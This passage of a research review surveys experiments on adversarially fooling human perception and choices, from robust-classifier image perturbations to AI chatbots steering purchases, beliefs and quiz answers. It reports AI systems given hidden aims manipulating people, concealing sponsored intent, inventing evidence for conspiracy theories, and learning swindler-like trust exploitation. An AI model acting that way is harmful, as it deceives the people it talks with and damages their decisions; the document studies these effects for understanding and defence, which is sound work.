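Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects by using a different kind of classifier to search for misleading images. While this "robust" classifier is being trained, an algorithm keeps altering the pictures to fool it, and the training corrects the classifier each time. This makes it harder to fool with tiny changes, and earlier work had suggested that the changes that do fool it look more meaningful to people.

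Gaziv and colleagues recruited 119 people online. In the main experiments, each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds without a mask, and the participant then chose one of nine kinds of animal. They limited the total change to a picture rather than the change to each pixel. With each colour value running from 0 to 1, the square root of the sum of the squared changes could be no more than 30. Two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart on this measure. Spread evenly, a change of 30 is about 20 levels per colour value on the 0 to 255 scale, ten times the smallest change that Veerabadran and colleagues used. Random noise of that size hardly affects what people say they see.

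Image changes found using an ordinary classifier hardly affected people's answers. With changes of the same size found using a robust classifier, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the changes targeted a particular animal, people named that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, within the same limit on the size of the change, had no such effect.

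The 60% is better evidence than the 90%. Someone who saw only a muddle and picked one of nine animals at random would miss the original 89% of the time. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test that included a "Cannot tell" button because a forced choice doesn't separate recognition from lucky guesses. Gaziv and colleagues offered no such button, but guessing can't explain why most answers named the animal the algorithm had chosen in advance.

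These results favour the second of Elsayed and colleagues' explanations, at least in part. Testing people only with ordinary classifiers would have led to the wrong conclusion that changes of this size didn't matter. Other experiments also support the second explanation. Veerabadran and colleagues compared two classifier designs and found that people responded more to pictures from the one that relied more on shape, as human vision does. They also describe a 2020 study by Yuan and colleagues, who fitted a network to the activity of face-selective neurons in macaques and used it to alter pictures. Both monkeys and people responded as the network predicted, although those changes were easy to see.

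In Gaziv and colleagues' experiments, images still had to be changed about twice as much to disrupt participants' perception as to disrupt a second robust classifier to the same degree. Using a more robust classifier to generate the images didn't always make them more disruptive. One trained against changes of up to 10 produced less disruptive images than one trained against changes of up to 3.

### Whether the picture still shows the same thing

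If an algorithm alters a photograph of a dog until most people say "fish", it may have put something fish-like in the picture, in which case those people are describing it correctly. Elsayed and colleagues could avoid this problem because people with unlimited time still saw the original animal, so the hurried answers could be counted as mistakes. They warned that research on fooling people who have no time limit would need a better standard than asking people what they see.

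Gaziv and colleagues tried viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds and found that the disruption hardly changed. That range covers a natural glance but not careful inspection. If people still saw a fish after a minute, it would be hard to say that their vision had failed, but if they saw the dog again, the picture would be more like an illusion that works at first sight.

One could instead judge answers by what stood in front of the camera. By that standard, anyone who answers "fish" is wrong, but so is anyone fooled by a skilful forgery, and forgery doesn't depend on a hidden flaw in human vision. The algorithm had to change these pictures surprisingly little, by less than a quarter of the difference between two ordinary photographs. Changes of the same size made in other ways had almost no effect. A search can evidently find small changes that alter what people see, whether or not we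 call the result a mistake.

Persuasion raises the same problem. If a letter persuades the teacher, her agreement can't show whether it gave her a good reason or exploited a weakness in her judgment.

### Where the stand-ins still go wrong

The most recent work complicates the idea that better classifiers will keep exposing more human weaknesses, though some of it does find that robust networks resemble the brain more closely. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) used tiny image changes to probe models of human brain activity and found this resemblance only in the robust models. But the resemblance doesn't establish that anyone can mislead a viewer.

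In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked for pictures on which robust classifiers disagree. They paired four of the best such classifiers in every combination and, for each pair, searched for pictures that one would label "lion", for example, and the other "container ship". An image generator kept the pictures looking roughly like objects. The search tried 22 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds, tracking which kinds scored well, and used no gradients.

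Sixty people then chose between the two labels for the 1,008 resulting pictures, with ten people judging each one. Every choice agreed with exactly one of the two classifiers, so the average agreement across all four had to be about 50%. One classifier could still have agreed with people far more often than the rest, but the scores ranged only from 48.6% to 51.3%. The participants mostly agreed with one another, and the majority answer among the others matched an individual's at least 85% of the time. Even on pictures where all ten people gave the same answer, each classifier matched them only about half the time.

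The same classifiers agreed with people more often, 65% to 72% of the time, on pictures aimed at other classifiers. So each had errors of its own, which showed up mainly when a search targeted them. An adversary who practised on a model of the teacher might find only errors specific to that model. Among 17 further classifiers, Reznik and colleagues found no sign that those with better scores on the usual robustness tests agreed more with people.

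Training for robustness controls how a classifier responds to pictures close to ordinary photographs, but does little to control how it responds to pictures further away. This fits with the success of Gaziv and colleagues, whose algorithm started from a photograph and stayed fairly close to it. Reznik and colleagues searched more freely and found pictures that people and classifiers judge differently. However, they weren't trying to fool people, so their results don't show that such pictures can't.

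These experiments also do not reveal weaknesses peculiar to one person, because each used the same pictures for many people and none searched for the picture most likely to fool a particular viewer. Reznik and colleagues mention a suggestion by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that individual brains may have such weaknesses, which stay hidden because it is so hard to tailor pictures to one observer. If people resemble the classifiers in this respect, a person who does well on pictures designed to fool others may do much worse on pictures designed to fool her.

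### From pictures to persuasion

People had looked at photographs for well over a century without noticing that a modest, carefully designed change could make most viewers mistake a dog for a fish. Their long record of seeing photographs correctly was no evidence of how they would respond to such changes, because nobody had tried them. The record of human vigilance against deception is somewhat more reassuring, because swindlers do try to fool people, but it covers only the tricks that human swindlers were able to find.

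The search would be much harder with letters. An attacker can alter a picture by tiny amounts and calculate how each change affects the stand-in, but words can't be altered so gradually, and adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning. The limit ε also has no clear counterpart, since nobody can say in general how much of a letter an adviser may change before he is making a different argument.

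The adviser could manage without a gradient, as Reznik and colleagues did, but their search could involve 11,000 candidates for a single picture. If he wrote to the teacher every day, he would need 30 years to get that many replies, so he would have to practise on other people or on a model of her. Algorithms trained on models of human choice already do something like this in simple games, but a model of how she decides about her savings would have to capture far more, including what she remembers, what worries her and whom she talks to.

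In the image experiments, viewers with "unlimited" time could study a picture for as long as they liked, but there was nothing new to learn about it. The teacher can wait a week, see whether the promised payment arrives and compare this month's letter with last month's. A change that sways her first impression might not survive any of these checks.

The results seem most likely to carry over to first impressions. People judge whether a face looks trustworthy in about a tenth of a second, within the range of viewing times Gaziv and colleagues tested. Elsayed and colleagues suggested in 2018 that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make him look more or less trustworthy. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues still called this an open question. If it works, the adviser could make his portrait look more trustworthy without changing anything the teacher would notice, though she would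 still have his letters to judge.

Asking her sister about the portrait might not help the teacher. The altered pictures in these experiments worked on many people, so if a similar alteration makes the face look honest to the teacher, it would probably look honest to her sister too. A second opinion is more useful against a trick that exploits something peculiar to the teacher, or against a claim that her sister knows is false.

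## Whether a learning algorithm can exploit human choices and biases

Choices in a simple game are easier to search than letters, because an algorithm can reward a player, see what the player does next and adjust. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used games like this in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* to test whether an algorithm trained against a model of human choice could then steer real people.

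### Practising on a simulated player

The simplest of their three games came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). The competition compared psychological principles with mathematical models as ways of influencing choices. A player chooses between two squares on a screen 100 times and learns after each choice whether it earned a cent. Before each choice, an algorithm decides whether each square will pay if chosen. It tries to make the player choose one square, the target, as often as possible. But it must place exactly 25 rewards on each square, so it can't simply put more rewards on the target.

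Dezfouli and colleagues began with choices that 484 people had made in this game when no such algorithm was working against them. They used these to train a recurrent network, a program that keeps a running summary of what a player has done and received, and uses it to predict the next choice. Training adjusts the network to reduce

loss = −Σ log P(the choice the person actually made)

where the sum covers every choice by every person. If the network gave a probability of 0.8 to what the person did, that adds 0.22 to the loss, while a probability of 0.2 adds 1.61. The network therefore improves by giving high probabilities to what people really do.

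The researchers then froze the network and used reinforcement learning to train a second algorithm against it, giving the algorithm a point whenever the simulated player chose the target. Training ran for up to 900,000 steps, which would have been impractical with human players.

Finally, 157 new people played against the trained algorithm. The network kept a running summary of each person's choices, which the algorithm used to place the next rewards. People chose the target 70% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if they had no preference between two squares with equal rewards. The simulated player had chosen it 76.4% of the time, so most of what the algorithm learned from that player also worked on people.

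There are about 6 × 10^46 ways to place the rewards, far too many to try blindly. The algorithm could still learn because every choice gave it some feedback, which is the condition the search argument depends on.

### Causing mistakes and gaining trust

In the second game, players saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for the common ones (90%) but not for the rare ones (10%). The algorithm could change only the order of the shapes, and it had no information about the person playing. After training on a model of 770 people, it was tested on 139 new players, who made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The algorithm had learned to put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to press the key by mistake, but not so many that players would become alert again. The difference, about two extra errors in 350 tries, is statistically clear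 but small.

The third game is closest to the teacher's situation. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units, worth a cent each, and decides how many to send to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee returns as much as he likes. If the investor sends 10, the trustee receives 30. He can return 10, which leaves both players with 20 for the round, or keep all 30, which leaves the investor with 10.

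People played the investor and the algorithm played the trustee. Dezfouli and colleagues built their model from the choices of 232 people who had received random repayments, and used it to train two versions of the algorithm. The greedy version was trained to earn as much as possible, and the fair version to make both players' totals equal. Against 209 new people, the greedy version earned significantly more than a trustee making random repayments. The fair version, tested on 155 people, left a significantly smaller gap between the players than either the greedy version or random repayments.

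The greedy algorithm made generous repayments at first, then reduced them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it sometimes returned 75% to encourage larger investments. Swindlers have long paid their first investors well for the same reason. Nobody described this method to the algorithm. It learned the method because people in the training data invested more after a good repayment.

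Investing more with someone who has paid well is usually sensible. The teacher might treat the first monthly payment from her adviser's fund as a test of his honesty. An adversary who knows this can pass the test several times before taking the rest of her money. The investors could have protected themselves completely by sending nothing and keeping their 20 units, but they would have given up whatever they could have earned from an honest trustee.

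### What the algorithm exploited

In the game with two squares, the algorithm mostly hid evidence of the other square's rewards. It put rewards on the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose that one. Some players tried the other square once, found nothing and went back to the target. The algorithm learned to put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

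A player can fall for this without being irrational. Someone who keeps finding rewards on one square and few on the other has good reason to prefer the first, unless she suspects that the rewards depend on her own behaviour. Dezfouli and colleagues also tried their method on a simple learning program that estimates the reward from each square. It chose the target 73.4% of the time. So control over the evidence may be enough to steer a learner, even one without specifically human weaknesses.

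The machine search also did no better than a pattern designed by hand. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe their entry in Dan and Loewenstein's competition in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. They suspected that people like regularity, so their algorithm rewarded every second choice of the target square at first, then every third, and so on up to every fifth. Choosing the other square interrupted the pattern. The other square's rewards appeared mainly when the player seemed committed to the target, or near the end of the game.

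The 262 people who faced this algorithm chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost the same rate that Dezfouli and colleagues got with theirs. The samples differed, so the comparison is imprecise, but searching on a model had no obvious advantage over the intuition of three researchers. That could mean there is little room to improve on human skill in this game, as Mercier would expect. It could also mean that both methods were crude. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues made several design decisions arbitrarily and think a better version would have more influence.

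Players gave up little in either case. Under the pattern algorithm, those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28 cents on average, and the others earned 24.6. A preference between two squares is also easy to change when the player starts with no reason to favour either.

### From a known bias to a chosen belief

To exploit a bias, an adversary must be able to trigger it, make it push in the direction he wants, and have it outweigh whatever else the person knows. Psychologists have documented many biases, but these only show that people's judgement departs from some standard, not that a clever enough adversary could make anyone believe anything.

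Repetition looks like a promising way to exploit human bias, since seeing a fake headline once roughly doubles how often people later call it true. If 5 in 100 readers would believe a headline the first time they saw it, about 10 would believe it after one earlier exposure. An adversary who writes to a million people would gain about 50,000 believers, but one who needs to convince a particular person would raise the chance of success by only about five percentage points.

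Governments have tried to improve people's decisions with nudges, which are interventions that make use of biases. An early example was to make organ donation the default, so that anyone who objects has to opt out. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis of many nudge studies, in which Maier and colleagues corrected for journals' tendency to publish successes. The average effect was then only 0.04 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.04 means the average person who received a nudge would score higher than about 52% of those who didn't.

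That average covers many techniques, and some may work much better than others. Nudges are also usually the same for everyone, whereas an adversary could drop whatever didn't work on a particular person. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a bias seen clearly in a laboratory will be strong elsewhere.

The attraction to regularity had a large effect in the game, but the designers controlled every reward there. They also say they can't tell whether people liked the pattern itself, the feeling of control it gave them, or something else. The teacher's adviser might exploit the same tendency by paying her on the first of every month, so that she is reluctant to withdraw her money and interrupt the payments. But the regular payments wouldn't make her believe that the state insures the fund, so he would still have to tell her that, and she could check whether it was true.

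### What a correspondent would need

The method that Dezfouli and colleagues used requires a good model of the person, a great deal of easily obtained practice, and control over what the person sees. Their algorithm decided the result of every choice. An adversary who can only write letters has much less control, because the teacher also hears from her bank, her newspaper and her sister. The adviser comes closest to the algorithm's position once she has invested and he can invent the fund's monthly statements.

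Practice is easier to get. If a million savers answered the adviser's letters, he would collect more replies in a day than the algorithm had training steps. But most would show only that someone was friendly or annoyed, and he might wait months to learn whether anyone had sent money. Simulated savers would decide at once and cost almost nothing.

But training the algorithm on the wrong model can make it much less effective. When Dezfouli and colleagues tested the algorithm trained on the simple learning program against their model of people, the simulated people chose the target only 58.1% of the time, instead of 76.4%. The algorithm had lost more than two thirds of its advantage over an even split.

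Even a good model may fail once an adversary uses it, because the adversary's tricks lead to situations that weren't in the data. These situations are out-of-distribution for the model, just as the adversary may be for the person. Dezfouli and colleagues reduced this problem by using very small networks. *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* lists ten units for the two-square game and three for the trust game. Networks this small could predict choices between a few options, but predicting a reply to a letter requires a model of language and of what the reader believes.

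Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tried to model persuasion in conversation. They asked people how strongly they agreed with a claim, such as that social media make people stupid, and asked again after each message from an AI persuader. About half barely changed their answers. The others changed theirs a lot early on, then went partly back to their original view. An adversary would benefit from knowing which group a person belonged to.

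The obvious stand-in for a person is a language model told to play one. Moore and colleagues found that such stand-ins could be extremely easy to persuade. One simulated person gave a claim about internet censorship a 3% chance of being true, and hardly changed its estimate when a strong AI system argued about it. When a program instead repeated one sentence stating its position, the estimate rose to 92%. Across 27 claims, the repeating program ranked first or second at persuading these stand-ins, against five advanced AI systems. An adversary that practised on them would therefore learn to keep sending the teacher the same sentence.

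The researchers also built a more careful simulator that represents a person as a small network of connected beliefs and updates those beliefs after each message. The repeating program came last on this simulator. An AI judge rated the simulated conversations about as humanlike as real ones, but its rating is weak evidence of what people would do.

A stricter test used a single claim and the answers of 76 people. It measured how closely each simulator, given similar starting beliefs, predicted a person's final beliefs and the changes in related beliefs. On a 100-point scale, the average error was 14.3 points for the careful simulator and 14.5 for the ordinary language model. Using another person with similar starting beliefs as the prediction gave an error of 15.1, so the models did about as well as that. This is useful but far from reproducing the person. Moore and colleagues leave open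 whether a persuader trained on such a simulator would do well with real people.

### Chatbots with hidden aims

Some experimenters have used real people instead of a simulated person and given a chatbot a hidden aim. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, assigned 233 people to imaginary problems about either money or emotions. One money problem was to choose a fitness tracker within a budget. There was one good option and three bad ones, including a suspiciously cheap tracker that was available only for pre-order and had few or no reviews. The emotional problems included a conflict with a close friend, and the bad options were unhealthy ways of coping.

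Participants rated four options, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns and rated the options again. The neutral chatbot tried to help. A second had hidden instructions to steer participants towards a particular bad option, and a third had the same instructions plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

| Chatbot | Money: moved to a bad option | Money: moved to the best option | Emotions: moved to a bad option | Emotions: moved to the best option |
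|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's summary gives slightly different figures for money, 62.3% with the hidden aim and 35.8% with the neutral chatbot, but the gap is large either way. The list of tactics didn't increase the share of people who moved to a bad option, though it was associated with somewhat larger changes in ratings for money problems and smaller ones for emotional problems.

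Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough, but their chatbot was also told to consider each person's emotions and vulnerabilities, and it had the results of their personality test. So the experiment shows that a list of textbook tactics added little to a chatbot that was already looking for weaknesses. The tactics may also have alarmed some people. In the money problems, 28.9% of those who faced the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those whose chatbot had the hidden aim but no list.

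Participants in this experiment chose products without brand names for an imaginary shopper, and they bought nothing themselves. With so little knowledge of the products and nothing at stake, most people would probably rely on an assistant that seemed helpful.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger set of experiments by Google DeepMind researchers, with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The researchers gave the AI model Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health. In one version they also told it to use manipulative techniques, and in the other they told it not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead. The experiments tested both stated beliefs and decisions about real money, and the model was able to change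 both.

Results varied between subjects and countries, and using manipulative techniques more often didn't consistently make the model more successful. Sabour and colleagues likewise found that textbook tactics added little. Someone who checks the adviser's letters for familiar tricks could therefore miss the ones that work.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports experiments in which 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book they would actually receive. They chose from a large catalogue in which the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot that only showed sponsored books first, 26.8% did, which was not significantly different. When the researchers told the chatbot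 to persuade people, 61.2% chose a sponsored book. The researchers used five leading AI models and found no significant differences between them.

The large effect therefore came from what the chatbot wrote, not from where it put the books. Only 22.3% of the people it tried to persuade reported noticing any bias. But the experiment had no human bookseller for comparison, so we can't tell whether the chatbots were better than a good one. The sponsored titles were also random, so people who followed the advice didn't necessarily get a worse book. Few participants cared much about their choice. When Salvi and colleagues offered a dollar instead of the book, more than 60% took the dollar.

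The chatbot persuaded fewer people when it was instructed to conceal its intent. The share choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%, and the share who noticed any bias fell to 14.6%. Concealment was hardly necessary with only a book at stake, since 55.5% still chose a sponsored title when a warning and clear labels showed what the chatbot was promoting. The adviser has more to lose if the teacher finds out what he is doing, so he would probably have to conceal his intent, even though that persuades fewer people.

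## What happens when AI persuaders outperform the best human persuaders

The e-book experiment had no human bookseller, but other researchers have compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders, and the AI systems are now more persuasive in text conversations. Mercier could still be right that persuasion has a ceiling not far above the most charismatic people alive. To test his view, we need to know how much more influence the AI systems had than the humans, and what they did differently to get it.

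### A contest with debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest test so far, four experiments in which 6,923 paid volunteers held 18,978 conversations. In the first three, a volunteer rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was either a person or one of several leading AI models, and nobody told the volunteer which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

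The human persuaders were ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, elite debaters and canvassers. The debaters had competed at world championships. They chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised on real volunteers and could win £1,000 bonuses. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers, and received the issues a week early.

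| Persuader | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The AI figure combines the first two experiments. The canvassers took part in the third, where the AI beat them by 5.9 points.

The AI outperformed the debaters by more than the debaters outperformed ordinary people. Coaching didn't close the gap, even though the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at key moments. In this setting, at least, human skill isn't the upper limit on persuasion.

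The persuaders within each group differed surprisingly little, which makes it less likely that a few brilliant individuals matched the AI without raising their group's average. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the standard deviation at 0.7 points. If that is right, even a debater three standard deviations better than the average debater, roughly the best in 700, would have an effect of only about 10.4 points. Experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might have done better, but none took part.

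### What happened when the AI slowed down

The AI's typical message was 294 words long and arrived in under a second, while a debater's was 54 words long and took about a minute and a half. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI persuaders to about the debaters' length and speed, with messages that averaged 55 words and took 92 seconds to arrive. The AI's effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of the coached debaters.

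This makes it less likely that the AI had found special wording that people can't resist, because such wording would probably fit into 55 words, though a trick that needs a long build-up might not. The slower AI clearly had less room for facts. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation at human speed, compared with about 37 at full speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect very closely (R² = 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the AI no longer had a significant advantage.

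The evidence that claims explain the AI's advantage is still partly indirect, because the researchers changed the length and speed of its replies together. Volunteers enjoyed talking to the slower AI less and felt less understood by it, but their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell about twice as far. The contest was also slightly unfair to the humans, who couldn't paste in prepared answers or type while they waited for a reply. With prepared answers, they would have fit more facts into the 14 minutes.

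The persuasive effect rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each additional claim added less than the one before. The AI's results at the two speeds give a rough idea of how much less:

extra effect ≈ 3.7 × ln(new number of claims ÷ old number)

Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points. On this estimate, another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims, or one every seven seconds of a 14-minute conversation, and the next 4.2 would take about 350. However clever it was, an AI that persuaded only by piling up facts would soon be limited by the reader's time in a single conversation. The teacher's adviser has much more time because he writes every day, but he also has to keep her reading.

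Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little, listeners may treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. If the last explanation is right, a persuader with enough information about that listener could make only that argument.

If so, the AI's supply of facts is another of Maynard's honest non-signals. No human speaker has been able to answer every objection at length in under a second, so listeners have had no chance to get used to it. The AI's advantage may come from something as ordinary as giving reasons, but it gives more of them than readers have encountered before.

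The human persuaders reported relying more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others, and the AI outperformed them by 6 points.

### The false claims that listeners missed

A persuader that makes more claims has more chances to say something false, and a vigilant listener ought to notice when it does. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to check persuaders' claims against the web, and asked volunteers whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between a persuader's share of inaccurate claims and the listener's sense of being lied to was 0.05, so inaccuracy accounted for about 0.25% (0.05 squared) of the variation in suspicion.

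This is the most direct measure of vigilance in any of the persuasion experiments, and the volunteers did badly. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and they left people feeling they had learned just as much. The result may understate the volunteers' vigilance. A listener may think her partner is mistaken without thinking he is lying, and errors by the automated checker would also make the correlation look weaker. One rating for a whole conversation can't show whether she quietly dismissed a particular claim. But if people had dismissed most of the false claims, those claims should have been less persuasive than the true ones.

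AI persuaders don't need superhuman cunning to deceive people, who were already poor at spotting strangers' lies. AI makes this weakness more serious because it can produce so many claims. In an earlier set of experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average across everything tested was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. The combined system would therefore make six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one on average.

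False claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, though. When the researchers told one model to make up evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Plenty of true facts support either side of a political issue, so a persuader may make false claims simply because it makes so many claims so quickly.

Lying helps more when the conclusion is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. A fact-check rated about 91% of the theories false. GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version argued for the theories just as readily and raised belief almost as much, by 11.9 points.

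One participant was 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aeroplanes to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o agreed and invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. This case is extreme, as only 7% of those who heard the case for a theory from the model without safeguards became at least 40 points more confident in it. Of those who heard the case against a theory, 16% became at least 40 points less confident. The truth may have some advantage in producing large shifts like these, even if the average changes in the two groups are about the same.

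Participants didn't see the dishonest AI as more biased than the one that argued against the theories. They rated its arguments as stronger and said it gave them more new information. Since people had chosen theories they found partly believable, the dishonest AI was also supporting something they already suspected. Both Porot and Mandelbaum and the *Traditions of Conflict* reviewer would expect people to be less guarded against arguments that fit their suspicions.

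Costello and colleagues then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by roughly two thirds, to 4.6 points, while its ability to argue against them hardly changed. Part of the fall came from conversations in which the model argued against the theory because the accurate facts contradicted it. But even when it argued for the theory as instructed, it persuaded people much less than before.

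It still persuaded some of them. In all these experiments, most of the AI's claims for a theory were accurate, and even the most accurate conversations raised belief in the theory. Wojtowicz's model of selective facts would predict this.

When a second AI corrected the false claims straight after the conversation, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. The participant who worried about aeroplanes finished at 10%. So the participants could still recognise a good argument, but had lacked the correct information until the second AI supplied it. The teacher's adviser won't arrange for anyone to correct him, so the teacher would depend on her sister or her bank to do it.

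### A quiz with a dishonest partner

The volunteers in those experiments lost nothing by believing something false. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers. In their main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took it alone, and others chatted with a partner, either a person or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The human partners earned money for persuading.

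People working alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when a human partner argued for the wrong answer, and to 55.1% when Claude did. Claude lowered accuracy about twice as much as the human partners, although people still got most of these questions right.

Claude's advantage also shrank as the quiz went on. On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed a human partner. The lead then fell by about a point per question, which would leave around four points by the tenth. The human partners' influence did not decline during the quiz. Liu and colleagues also analyzed the two kinds of question separately and found that Claude's influence declined significantly only when it argued for wrong answers.

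Some people stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. They followed its advice 72.6% of the time before this happened and 60.5% of the time afterward. The same experience with a human partner made no real difference. A second model, DeepSeek v3, showed a similar pattern. It started about seven points ahead of the human partners and lost 0.8 points per question.

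This is the best evidence so far for Mercier's view. After his argument from animal signals, he still needed a mechanism that works within a listener's lifetime, and here people became warier of a better persuader within ten questions. The only warning they received was a general one that their partner's input might not be helpful.

But it depended on their knowing some of the answers. If all ten questions had been about offshore funds, the teacher might never have caught Claude being wrong. Claude also did nothing to protect its reputation, because the researchers decided at random when it would mislead. An adversary could give the teacher good advice about everything she can check and bad advice only about the one thing she can't, much as the algorithm in the trust game began with generous repayments.

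Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's advantage came partly from confident language, since Claude used more words like "completely" and "totally". That can't be the whole explanation, because in the contest with debaters the AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders and still won.

### Whether stronger systems keep gaining

If persuasion has a ceiling, better AI systems should gain less and less as they approach it. This happened with short written messages. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 25,982 Americans, some of whom read messages from 24 language models. On the simplest curve fitted to the results, the persuasive effect rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of a model's size, or about 2.9 points for every tenfold increase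 in size.

A curve that flattens sooner fitted the data better. It predicted that a model a hundred times the estimated size of the biggest ones would be only 1.25 points more persuasive. The larger models seemed to do better mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic. The best models already did this perfectly, so they had little left to gain.

None of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than messages the researchers had written. Messages by professional writers aren't always harder to beat. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4's messages on three divisive American issues with messages by political consultants. GPT-4's messages were more persuasive by two or three points on average, though not on every issue.

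In the *Levers* experiments with 76,977 British adults, a conversation with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Here too, size helped only gradually, as each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, so later training can matter more than another hundredfold increase in computing power.

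One training method is a small version of the search that the teacher's adviser might carry out. Hackenburg and colleagues used about 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. Before each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model chose one. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points for models that anyone can download, but by only about 0.6 for the leading commercial models. The commercial models' possible replies may have been too similar for the choice to matter much.

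Writing more candidates would also bring diminishing returns. If the replies vary in persuasiveness along a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average 1.6 standard deviations better than a typical one, the best of 1,000 is 3.2 better, and the best of a million is 4.9 better. These gains assume that the second model can always recognise the best reply. A persuader could do better if it rewrote its replies after seeing what worked, instead of choosing from a fixed batch, or if its candidates differed more. The experiment covers only a short and simple search, so it is weak evidence against the search argument.

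Giving the AI a person's opinions, or training it on those opinions together with details such as age and politics, helped surprisingly little, adding about 0.4 points on average and never more than one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results count against the common fear that AI will be more persuasive because it can tailor its messages to each person. But a questionnaire contains much less information than everything the teacher ever wrote, and the adviser couldn't infer that she is lonely just from knowing that she is 68 and votes Labour.

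Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the best combination of everything they had tested would have an effect of 15.9 points. Newer models averaged 13.9 points in the contest with debaters. These figures give no sign that persuasion on British policy questions is rising sharply as models improve. They also can't show that progress has stopped, because they come from different issues and volunteers, and the second figure averages several models.

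On conspiracy theories, by contrast, Costello and colleagues found that three newer models raised belief much more than GPT-4o had: Claude Opus 4.6 by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for the theories and lowered belief by 14 points. The results are only roughly comparable with the earlier study's, because the researchers recruited the participants separately and used no human persuaders, but they show no obvious ceiling on persuasion.

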